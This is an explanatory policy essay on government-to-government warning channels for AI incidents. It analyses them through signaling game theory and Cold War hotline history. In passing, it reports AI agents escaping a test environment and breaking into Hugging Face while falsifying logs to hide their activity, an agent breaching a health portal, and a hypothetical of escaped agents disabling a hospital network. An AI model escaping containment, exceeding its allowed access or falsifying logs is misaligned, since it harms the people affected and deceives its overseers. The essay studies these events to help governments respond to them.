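# Government-to-government warning channels for AI security incidents between rival states

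## What a warning channel is and how it can fail

A warning channel is an agreed route for one government to contact another about a dangerous event, with named offices at both ends. The best-known is the direct line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through accident, unexpected behaviour or misuse. American texts about the channel use the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

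Warning channels are meant to address the risk that a government can easily see provocation where none was intended, or mistake an accident for a deliberate act. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, quotes a US working paper that raised this worry in December 1962. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking their own actions on computers, add a new source of such mistakes, because an agent can break into a foreign system without anyone ordering it to. The US-Chinese hotline proposal could cover such a break-in. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (Tom's Hardware, relaying Reuters) mentions notice of an autonomous system's action that the other side might misread as an attack.

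### Hotline, notification duty, dialogue, verification

Press reports call the US-Chinese arrangement a hotline, a notification system and an alert channel, more or less interchangeably. These are different commitments.

A hotline is a channel that both sides keep ready for urgent messages in a crisis. Governments that set one up promise to maintain and staff it, but not to use it or to tell the truth on it. Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit" and gives examples of leaders who used one to make threats.

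A notification duty is a commitment to report a defined kind of event to another state within a set time. It needs a trigger, which is an agreed description of an event serious enough to report. A good trigger leaves little room for dispute about whether an event qualifies. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the World Health Organization's rules, which require a state to report any occurrence of smallpox, however few the cases. States can also use a hotline to fulfil a notification duty, as Washington and Moscow agreed to do in 1971 for certain accidents and missile launches. For AI, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a voluntary channel for sudden events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. Voluntary terms are easier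 to agree on, but they allow a government to stay silent about an incident without breaking a commitment.

A regular dialogue consists of scheduled meetings, so governments would not wait for one to report an emergency. The American and Chinese militaries hold such meetings on safety at sea. In Shanghai in November 2026, they reviewed a year of encounters between ships and aircraft under their common rules and picked topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses those talks as a model for an AI dialogue that would write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Under this plan, the regular meetings would establish what triggers a warning through the faster channel.

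Verification means that one state, or a trusted third party, checks whether another state is doing what it promised. Many promises lack it. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A hotline with no other obligations attached leaves little to verify, which is part of its political appeal. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American AI development, and warns against letting the talks move towards enforceable limits. A duty to notify is harder to reconcile with that view, because the receiving state will eventually want to know whether it is being told everything it should be.

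### A hospital network in state B

Suppose a company in state A runs several hundred AI agents in a security test. The agents get out of the test environment, break into a hospital network in state B and disable it. Surgeons cancel operations and ambulances drive to other towns. Within hours, B's investigators trace the traffic to servers in A. They cannot tell from the trace alone whether a test went wrong or A's intelligence service attacked with the company as cover.

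The case is invented but plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, gave VOA, the American state broadcaster, almost the same example of an incident the US-Chinese channel would be for: an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. American planners have rehearsed a larger incident. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four exercises they ran in which people playing the senior members of the National Security Council had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

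An honest warning from A would help B a good deal. It has to pass from the company to A's government, then to a duty officer in B, and then to whoever in B decides on a response, and it can go wrong at every stage.

A's government may not know about the incident. The company's engineers see that agents have left the test environment, but they do not see the hospital. Gomez and colleagues found the same split in their cases, where the developer observes the dangerous event, the harm happens outside its systems, and no single party sees both. Reporting rules that wait for confirmed harm make the problem worse. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time), treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. Gomez and colleagues read other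 parts of the law as setting thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, which an outage that injured thirty patients would not meet.

Gomez and colleagues propose instead to escalate any loss of developer control at once, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. They applied their scheme to ten incidents and classified five as needing international coordination, two as deserving an alert and three as needing no international response. The incident closest to the hospital case involved a misaligned autonomous agent (one pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and was classified as deserving only an alert. The scheme's own designers did this exercise on paper, so it reveals more about gaps in the rules than about how officials would behave.

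Even a company that fully understands an incident may have no national authority to report it to. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the American reporting deadlines as 24 hours in California, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Both reports go to a state government, which would then have to alert Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that neither country has much of a reporting system, and that knowing too little about incidents at home could itself cause confusion abroad. They would start on the channel anyway, because building it will take time and the risks are growing faster than the reporting systems.

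A may also know about the incident and stay silent, because disclosing it would mean admitting that oversight failed and perhaps inviting claims for damages. In a European exercise described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the model causing the trouble came from a developer that the state had publicly backed and funded, so acting against the firm meant admitting a governance failure. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a similar silence in a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which language models played both governments. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models did not disclose their own accidents, even though the set-up prompted them to consider doing so, and they read their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Language models are not governments, and their silence may reflect only a limited repertoire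 of messages. Still, a warning channel exists to prevent this combination, in which one side does not disclose an accident and the other takes it as deliberate.

The warning may come too late. In October 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. Messages now travel faster, but procedure can still delay them. Karson and Koh report that the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. If a company took the full 72 hours that New York allows and A's officials then booked a call on a similar line, the warning would be five days old.

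A warning channel also fails if nobody answers. China did not answer American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh cite these cases among their evidence that politics affects the use of crisis lines. They suggest housing an AI channel in civilian agencies and using it for routine exchanges, so that an incoming message is nothing unusual. A leadership could still refuse to answer as a deliberate signal.

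If the duty officer does answer, they may doubt who sent the warning. A third state or a criminal group might forge one to keep B passive while an attack continues. Engineers can make such forgery much harder. The Nautilus Institute (2020) and two partner organisations described CATALINK, a design for a hotline that would carry "secure and verifiable" messages between leaders and use as few components as possible.

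A genuine warning can still fail to reach a decision-maker in time. Someone has to recognise that a technical note about escaped agents explains a hospital outage, and then get it to a minister before the minister acts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in governing frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for diplomacy with China to reduce risk. China has a similar problem with its own ministries and agencies. Karson and Koh would pair diplomats with technical staff, matching the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests American models, and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator. Sending every warning straight to the top wouldn't solve the problem either, because, as Miller notes, a line between leaders bypasses most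 of the government, including the people who might know whether the message makes sense.

### Authenticity and credibility

Even if every link in the channel works and B's minister has a message that undoubtedly comes from A's government, she still has to decide whether to believe it. In the message, A's government states that the agents belonged to a company, that they escaped from a test and that nobody ordered an attack.

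A message is authentic if there is proof of who sent it. To be credible, it must also give its receiver good reason to believe its content. Codes and secure equipment don't make a message credible, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message over the same line with valid codes. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that a false one is as easy to send as a true one. Miller accepts that a "malign and mendacious actor" could use a hotline for deception. He also quotes a 2014 report in which Chatham House, the London institute, held that hotlines work only if each side trusts the person at the other end to want the crisis resolved. Rival governments may find this requirement hard to meet, since they install hotlines because they distrust each other.

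A warning from A can be authentic and sincere but still wrong, because A's ministry can only pass on what the company told it, and the company can only report what its records show. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

A's message contains three claims. The first is about what the agents did. A can support it with checkable evidence, information that B can test for itself, such as the addresses the agents worked from and the times at which they moved. B's technicians can compare these with the hospital's own records. The second is that the company has stopped the agents, and B can watch for further traffic. The third is that nobody in A intended any of this. It matters most for retaliation, but a list of addresses can't prove it, since an attacker would have an accurate list too. A may therefore need a costly signal, an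 act or statement that a sender with different intentions would have to give up too much to imitate. Handing over whatever B needs to restore the hospital's systems might work. A state that had disabled the network to put pressure on B would lose that pressure, although a state content with one day of damage could still provide this help.

### Opposed aims

The United States and China have partly opposed aims. Each wants to lead in AI, or at least to deny the other a decisive lead, and they disagree about the rules for competing. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) reports that Trump vowed at the November summit of Pacific Rim economies to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, while Xi has urged countries to share the technology fairly and regulate it. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American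 models by training on their output, which Beijing called groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Even so, one side's loss is not always the other's gain. If B strikes back for an attack that A never ordered, A suffers for a company's mistake and B has started a conflict over an accident. Analysts at Brookings add that retaliating with AI-enabled weapons creates new chances for a system to fail and escalate the crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the AI policy specialist Chris Meserole, who expects that a military AI accident would be exceedingly hard to de-escalate if another state read it as aggression.

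Rivals build channels because they share an interest in avoiding that outcome, but this shared interest does not make their messages believable. B has grounds to suspect a cover story. A hesitates to send the evidence that might persuade B, because a competitor would also want to know how the agents got in and which model drove them. Triolo thinks the durability of a US-Chinese channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

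The hospital case raises three questions. The first is when a government should believe a warning from a rival. Formal models give conditions for this, which can be tested against real messages using the record of hotlines and of duties to report accidents and missile launches. The second is how governments judge each other's intentions before any message arrives. Archives record what leaders and their advisers thought of a rival at the time, but only for a small number of crises. Experiments can vary one cue at a time, though their settings are artificial. The third is which disagreements about the purpose of AI development make notification and verification hard to sustain. Official texts from both capitals help answer this, as do technical studies of what rivals could check without exposing their secrets. The AI incidents of 2026 matter for all three questions because agents had actually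 begun to cross borders by then. Australia reported that one of OpenAI's agents had breached a government health data portal.

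## Formal models of when to believe a rival's warning

Signaling models describe how one party can convince another. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver has to act after seeing what the sender does. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the field, traces the theory to Michael Spence's work on job applicants and Amotz Zahavi's work on animals. In Spence's model, an employer cannot observe an applicant's ability but can observe her education, which an able person acquires more easily. Political scientists later applied the same approach to crises between states. In the hospital case, A's government is the sender and B's minister is the receiver, who wants to know whether the outage was an accident.

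### What the message does to B's belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new information, shows how much a warning from state A should change state B's belief that an incident was an accident rather than an attack. Suppose B initially considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that A would send the message "it was an accident" after 80% of accidents and, falsely, after 40% of attacks, and would otherwise stay silent. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, B would then receive 80 true claims and 40 false ones, so the message raises B's belief in an accident from 50% to 67%. A would stay silent after 20 of the accidents and 60 of the attacks, so silence lowers B's belief to 25%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often governments lie about such incidents.

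The message doubles the minister's odds that the incident was an accident, because A is twice as likely to send it after an accident as after an attack. It would also double the odds for a more suspicious minister, but if she started at a 20% probability of an accident, she would reach only 33%.

A 67% chance of an accident makes it twice as likely as an attack, so she should hold back unless leaving a real attack unanswered would be more than twice as bad as retaliating for an accident.

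The 40% figure matters a great deal, and it isn't obvious why it should be so low. A government that had disabled a foreign hospital would seem to have strong reason to call it an accident. The models differ mainly in what keeps a guilty sender from doing so.

### Cheap talk

Sobel concludes that if sending a message does not in itself leave the sender worse off, communication can always fail completely. A receiver who expects meaningless messages ignores them, and a sender who expects to be ignored has no reason to choose them carefully. Game theorists call this outcome babbling, and it can occur even between parties who want exactly the same thing. Two governments could therefore have a working line, well-trained staff and a shared interest in avoiding war, and still learn nothing from each other because neither expects to.

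The other consequence is that cheap talk can inform a receiver only if different senders want different things from her. Every job applicant wants the highest wage, so every applicant would claim to be brilliant, and the employer would learn nothing from the claim. Likewise, in the hospital case, A wants B to hold its fire whether A had an accident or attacked in secret. It will claim an accident equally often in either case, so the claim will leave the minister's estimate at 50%.

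If A attacked to extract a concession, it has to reveal itself, because B can't give in to a demand without knowing who is making it. The 40% overall rate of false claims could therefore arise if half of all possible attackers want to stay hidden and claim an accident as often as an honest government would, while the other half want B to know and never claim one. In that case, the message helps B rule out open coercion but not a covert attack.

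Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align. The sender knows a value on a scale. Both sides want a stronger response when the value is higher, but the sender's preferred response always differs somewhat from the receiver's. The paper shows that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender never reports the exact value, only a range that contains it.

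For example, suppose A knows how many of B's 100 hospitals the escaped agents have reached, with every number equally likely. B wants to disconnect exactly that many. A expects a claim for damages from every hospital B disconnects, so it wants B to disconnect ten fewer. If B believed exact figures, A would subtract ten from each. B would learn to add ten back, and A would then subtract more. B can rely on two vaguer messages, "70 or fewer" and "more than 70". It disconnects 35 hospitals after the first and 85 after the second, the middle of each range. A never gains by sending the wrong message. If the true number is 70, A wants B to disconnect 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. Below 70 A prefers 35, and above 70 it prefers 85.

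The further the two sides' interests diverge, the fewer ranges A can use. If A wanted B to disconnect five fewer hospitals, A could use three ranges. If it wanted 25 fewer, B could believe nothing A said. B should therefore distrust a precise figure from a rival with a stake in the response unless it can check the figure, but it may still believe a rough one. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in part of the original proof, but the theorem stands. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that people in laboratory experiments convey less as their interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but consistently reveal more than it predicts.

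Later theorists found ways for cheap talk to convey more information, and Sobel's survey describes two that suit a warning channel. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that a sender may be able to rank things credibly even when she could not credibly describe any one of them. A might be unable to convince B how badly the agents have damaged either B's hospitals or its power companies, yet B could believe A about which of the two need help first. The other way is to ask a second informed party. If A's government and the company report separately and at the same time, B can compare their accounts, and each risks being contradicted by the other if it lies. This can produce honest reports if neither sender's preferences are too far from B's, but it works less well if the two have agreed on a story beforehand.

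### A reputation for honesty

Anne Sartori's article *The Might of the Pen* (2002) starts from the fact that rival governments deal with each other repeatedly. In her model, a state caught bluffing has trouble being believed in later disputes, when it will need to be, so it has a reason to be honest even when a bluff might succeed today. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* counts this among several mechanisms by which talk that requires no direct sacrifice can change what states believe about each other's intentions, even when adversaries talk in private. Sartori notes in her publication list, *Research & Publications*, that the article's mathematics contains typos, and she refers technical readers to the appendix of her book.

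A's incentive to be honest depends on how often it expects to need the channel and how likely B is to discover a lie. Suppose a false claim of accident would gain A 10 units, B would find out half the time, and every future warning that B believes is worth 4 units to A. A then does better by being honest only if exposure would deprive it of more than five believed warnings. If better forensics let B uncover four lies in five, the loss of four would be enough. Users therefore have more to lose by lying on a channel that carries frequent small notices than on one kept for catastrophes, which supports the routine exchanges that Karson and Koh recommend.

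Sartori's mechanism has limits when applied to warnings instead of threats. A government that doubts a threat can call the bluff and soon learn whether the other side will fight, but it has no similar way to test a claim that an incident was an accident. B may suspect an attack for years without proof, and A suffers no penalty for a lie that B never discovers. A can also be punished for an honest mistake. If A passes on a company's falsified logs in good faith and B treats this as a lie, A may stay silent next time. Reputation also protects B least in the largest crises, because A gains more from a single successful lie as the crisis grows, while the value of being believed about small incidents later does not increase.

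### Costly signals, public and private

If words alone don't persuade a rival, a government can send a costly signal. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance that he cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty that he will suffer only if he fails to follow through. The usual penalty is audience costs, Fearon's term for the harm a leader suffers at home for going back on a public threat or commitment. In the equilibria of his models, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although the ability to do so carries a greater risk of war.

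Fearon wrote about threats and commitments, but A could use both devices in a warning. It could sink costs by shutting down the company's data centre the same night. It could also tie its hands by having its head of government publicly declare that no state agency took part and invite an inquiry that could expose a lie.

Such a signal tells B something only if it costs an innocent government and a guilty one different amounts. Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to A, whether it is innocent or guilty. If the signal costs 2 units after an accident and 12 after an attack, only an innocent government would send it, so B can believe it. If it cost 8 units in both cases, a guilty government would send it too, and if it cost 12 in both, neither would. Spence's argument about education depends on the same condition, since a degree would reveal nothing about ability if everyone found it equally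 hard to earn. Closing a data centre may fail the condition, because it may cost an attacker no more than it costs an innocent government. Helping B to restore the hospital's systems comes closer to meeting it. Even when the signal works, the innocent government loses 2 units that it could have kept if B had been able to see the truth directly.

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, argued that private communication, such as a message over a hotline, can work even though audience costs seem to require an audience. Earlier models made only the sender answerable to a public. Kurizaki made the receiver answerable to one as well, and found that a private threat, though of limited credibility, can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. This is because a leader finds it easier to give way when his own voters aren't watching.

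When A warns B, it is asking B for restraint, which is also a kind of concession. If A announces the accident on television, B's minister must decide within hours whether to accept the explanation while her opponents call for retaliation. If A uses the channel instead, she has time to check the explanation and can accept it under less political pressure. But A risks little at home by lying in a message that only a few officials ever read. A could try to get some of the advantages of both private and public warnings by sending the message privately and promising to publish an inquiry's findings by a fixed date.

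### Resolve and reassurance

A government that sends one of Fearon's signals usually wants to convince a rival that it will fight, whereas A's government wants to convince B that it did not mean to start a fight. These aims can call for opposite actions. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) pointed out that mobilising an army both sinks costs and raises the chance of winning a war. When his model includes both effects, bluffing is possible, contrary to Fearon's result. Mobilisation is also a poor way to calm a rival, because the mobilising state's higher chance of winning puts the rival in more danger.

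Suppose A sends its message about the escaped agents and puts its cyber forces on alert to discourage a hasty response. An honest A might well do this, but an A that had attacked would have even more reason to, because it would expect retaliation. The alert is expensive and may show that A is ready to fight, but it gives B no reason to believe the escape was an accident and some reason to doubt it. The same is true of a threat attached to the warning.

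Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modeled when a signal can reassure the other side. In his model, a trustworthy player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, an untrustworthy player prefers exploitation, and neither player knows which type it faces. Costly signals can build trust between trustworthy players if such players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd discussed Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War in light of this result.

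In the hospital case, A could take such a risk by describing the weakness in its own systems that let the agents escape. B could use the information to repair its networks or to attack A's. Suppose A sees a 50% chance that B would attack, and regaining B's trust is worth 10 units to an honest A but only 6 to a dishonest A that wants B off its guard before attacking again. The honest A would then disclose a weakness only if B's attack would do less than 20 units of harm, and the dishonest A only if it would do less than 12. A disclosure that exposes A to between 12 and 20 units of harm can therefore show B that A is honest. A dishonest A would also make a less risky disclosure, so that would not help B tell the two apart, and even an honest A would refuse to make a riskier one.

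If A fears B more and puts the chance of abuse at 80%, the useful range falls to 7.5–12.5 units. In this simplified version, A can therefore reassure B even when it deeply distrusts B, and smaller disclosures become informative, provided B understands how risky they look to A. The useful range disappears if a dishonest A values B's trust as highly as an honest one does. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found support for the direction of its predictions.

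An announcement may sometimes become credible because of how others react to it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that leaders can reveal a real intention to cooperate just by announcing it, if firms under intense competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect cooperation to follow. Something similar might happen if a government announced new limits on AI agents and its companies rebuilt their products to comply. That would take months, though, so it could do little to help a minister who has to decide tonight whether to believe a warning.

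### Evidence, and what silence means

In the models discussed so far, a guilty government can always send the same message as an innocent one. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes different games, in which sellers influence buyers by giving them verifiable information that they can withhold but not falsify. Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, in separate work published in 1981, showed that under certain conditions withholding information achieves nothing.

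To see why, imagine that B could score A's records from 0 to 100 by how well they support the claim of an accident. If the records would score 100, A shows them. B then knows that a silent A has at most 99, so an A with 99 does better to show its records than to let B assume a lower score. The same reasoning applies to 98 and so on down the scale, until B can treat silence as a sign of the worst possible records. Theorists call this process unravelling. Sobel points out that it produces full disclosure without the waste of costly signals, in a situation where cheap talk would produce none.

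Suppose that, in the Bayes example, checkable evidence makes false claims harder to send and cuts them from 40% to 5% of attacks. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, A now sends 80 true claims and 5 false ones, so a claim raises B's belief in an accident to 94%. A stays silent in the other 20 accidents and 95 attacks, so silence lowers that belief to 17%. At 94%, B should hold back unless leaving an attack unanswered would be more than 16 times as bad as retaliating by mistake.

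The remaining 5% allows for forgery. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a case between evidence that nobody can fake and words that anybody can send. Senders in the model can lie but face a penalty for it, and they tend to exaggerate. Technical logs fit this case because a careful attacker could fabricate them, but the fakes would have to match records on B's own machines that the attacker may never have seen.

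Unravelling depends on conditions that an AI incident may not meet. Disclosure has to be free, and both sides have to agree on which records look better. The sender must also be able to prove the fact that matters. Sobel's example is a pianist who can show that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she plays no better, because she may have been holding back. A has the same difficulty proving that nobody ordered an attack.

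Disclosing records can also harm a government by revealing secrets. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, calls information proprietary if releasing it could change a firm's future earnings, and the inner workings of an AI agent plainly fit that description. If disclosure would be harmful, a government with only moderately helpful records may rationally withhold them, so B should judge its silence less harshly.

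Dye's article addresses the more basic question of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. His answer was that shareholders can't be sure whether the manager knows anything. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the argument in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no information, so managers disclose good news and withhold bad news.

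Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and B responds to silence according to the average score of all the silent cases, counting an uninformed A at 50. A will then show its records only if they score above that average. If A has learned of the incident in half of all cases, the cut-off is about 41, so an informed A hides any records that score lower. If A has learned of it in nine cases out of ten, the cut-off drops to 24. It reaches zero, which is full unravelling, only if A always knows.

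The same ignorance also makes a warning weaker evidence of an accident. Suppose A's government learns of only half its accidents in time, so it warns in 40% of them instead of 80%. The following table compares the results for a minister who initially puts the probability of an accident at 50% and one who puts it at 20%.

| Share of accidents in which A warns | Share of attacks in which A falsely claims an accident | Starting at 50%: after message / after silence | Starting at 20%: after message / after silence |
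|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% (no evidence) | 67% / 25% | 33% / 8% |
| 80% | 5% (checkable evidence) | 94% / 17% | 80% / 5% |
| 40% | 40% (no evidence) | 50% / 50% | 20% / 20% |
| 40% | 5% (checkable evidence) | 89% / 39% | 67% / 14% |

Without evidence, the message now has no effect. A is no less honest than before, but it claims an accident equally often after accidents and attacks, so the claim can't help B tell them apart. With evidence, the message keeps most of its effect. Silence becomes much less informative, and a minister who started at 50% would still think an accident 39% likely after hearing nothing. Evidence can therefore keep A's warnings credible, but it doesn't help when A sends no warning because it doesn't know it should.

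Domestic reporting rules therefore matter to a foreign receiver. If B knew that companies in A had to report escaped agents within hours, and that they did so, it could draw a firmer conclusion from A's silence. But A's officials may prefer to keep the option of saying nothing, and weak reporting rules let them claim they were never told, which B cannot easily disprove.

### Irrational leaders and divided governments

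All these models assume that both sides weigh costs and probabilities consistently. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon names two explanations of war that drop this assumption. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs, or they may enjoy the benefits of war while other people suffer the costs. Either could make a warning fail. An angry minister may ignore the evidence. A minister who expects to gain at home from a show of force may believe the warning and still retaliate, because her payoff depends on her career as well as on whether A is guilty.

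The models also treat each government as a single actor. If A's intelligence service had used the company as cover without informing the foreign ministry, the ministry would sincerely deny an attack. Suppose that in one attack out of five, the service hides its role from the ministry and prepares logs that pass B's checks, and the ministry then sends its message as often as it would after a real accident. The rate of false claims rises from 5% to 20%, and B's belief after a message with evidence falls from 94% to 80%, even though the ministry lies no more often than before. The ministry's reputation for honesty gives B little protection here, because the service that deceived the ministry may care little about preserving it.

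B, the state receiving the warning, is also internally divided. A model that treats it as a single receiver leaves out cases where the evidence convinces B's technicians but reaches the minister from an agency she distrusts.

Finally, Sobel's basic model assumes that the receiver's starting belief is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. A would need this knowledge to choose how much evidence to send, but a government in the first hours of a crisis is unlikely to have it. B has to guess how often A would lie, with few earlier incidents to go on. Distrust therefore affects the calculation twice, through B's starting belief and through its guess about A's lying. If the minister starts at 20% and thinks A would falsely claim an accident in 70% of attacks, an unsupported message moves her only to 22%, even if A has never lied on the channel.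 She can raise her estimate only from A's past behavior or from something in the message that she can test without relying on A's word.

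## Case histories of crisis hotlines

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used their hotline during the Cold War. Scholars can readily read the messages from only one, the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. American and Soviet documents reveal a good deal about a few other crises. Some of the most informative cases involve calls that nobody answered.

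### Cuba in 1962 and the link of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet leaders had no direct line. On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. His letter reached the American embassy in Moscow at about 10 a.m. Washington time, and the embassy took almost eleven hours to cable all of it home. Such delays were normal. According to WBEZ, a Chicago radio station, it took 12 hours to receive, decode and translate a message. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, says it could take up to 24.

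By the next day, the United States had not invaded Cuba. In Plokhy's account, Khrushchev decided that the Americans were backing down and added a demand that they remove their missiles from Turkey. Radio Moscow broadcast the demand, which was fast but made it public. The broadcast surprised Kennedy's advisers, who had read the private offer only hours earlier. Kennedy accepted that offer and ignored the broadcast, while his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Kurizaki's argument about secrecy fits this episode well, since Kennedy could concede on Turkey only if American voters didn't know. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba on 28 October, again by radio, and the broadcast began before the editors had finished the text.

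In autumn 1962, Soviet officials falsely assured Kennedy that they were sending Cuba only defensive weapons, so when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, Kennedy wanted proof. American aircraft photographed the launch sites as Soviet crews dismantled them, and Soviet sailors uncovered missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American pilots could count them.

Simon and Simon trace the idea of a direct line to a 1958 suggestion by the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed the need for one. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, and each would translate the messages it received. Each government also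 prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and gave the receiver's set to the other side's embassy. A radio circuit served as backup in case the cable failed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013), the cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow.

The hotline's designers chose teletype, which prints messages typed at the other end, instead of the telephone. They worried that conversation would invite hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations. Operators at both ends have sent each other test messages around the clock, often passages from literature, so that either side would soon notice a fault. The agreement dealt thoroughly with delay and forgery but did not address whether the messages would be true.

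An American working paper quoted by FAS proposed reserving the link for emergencies, so that other uses would not make it less effective. Until June 1967 the leaders themselves exchanged only New Year greetings on it, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about an episode described below. Neither leader had experience judging the other's messages on it in a crisis.

### The Six-Day War, 1967

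Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967. At 7:47 that morning, Washington time, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first substantive message on the hotline. He called for an end to the fighting and asked Washington to restrain Israel. President Johnson's reply left at 8:57 and took two minutes to arrive, according to the State Department's *159. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Johnson took Kosygin at his word and wrote that he was pleased to learn of the premier's efforts for peace.

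Simon and Simon argue that Moscow probably drafted the message before the war and sent it to gain time for its Arab allies. Kosygin mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. He had also inspected the hotline machine beforehand and remarked that he might need it soon. This evidence is circumstantial, and Simon and Simon allow that Moscow may simply have been badly informed.

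Johnson's operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the premier and, on their advice, addressed the reply to "Comrade Kosygin". The greeting made the Soviet leaders wonder whether the president was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled this in a memorandum printed in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

A 1967 dispute over American aircraft carriers shows that a hotline message can help end a false accusation when the recipient can check the facts. Egypt accused American planes of joining the Israeli attack, and Soviet media repeated the charge. Johnson's complaints through ordinary diplomats achieved little. On 6 June he complained on the hotline and added that Kosygin knew where the carriers were. Moscow then asked its own ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part, so Kosygin did not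 have to rely on Johnson's word. According to Simon and Simon, the ships reported that none had, and the charge disappeared from Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson what his ships had reported, so American diplomats went on rebutting an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers launched planes towards a war zone in which the Soviet Union had ships and allies. At 11:17 a.m. Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate, and asked him to inform the proper parties. Kosygin answered 63 minutes later that he had passed the message to Egypt's President Nasser. Thompson thought the exchange had made a big impression on the Russians.

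Johnson's message, however, omitted that the fleet's commander had at first authorised the pilots to destroy attacking forces if necessary to protect the ship. The commander had recalled the strikes by the time the message left Washington, but a Soviet listener who had picked up the first order and missed the recall could have thought Johnson was lying.

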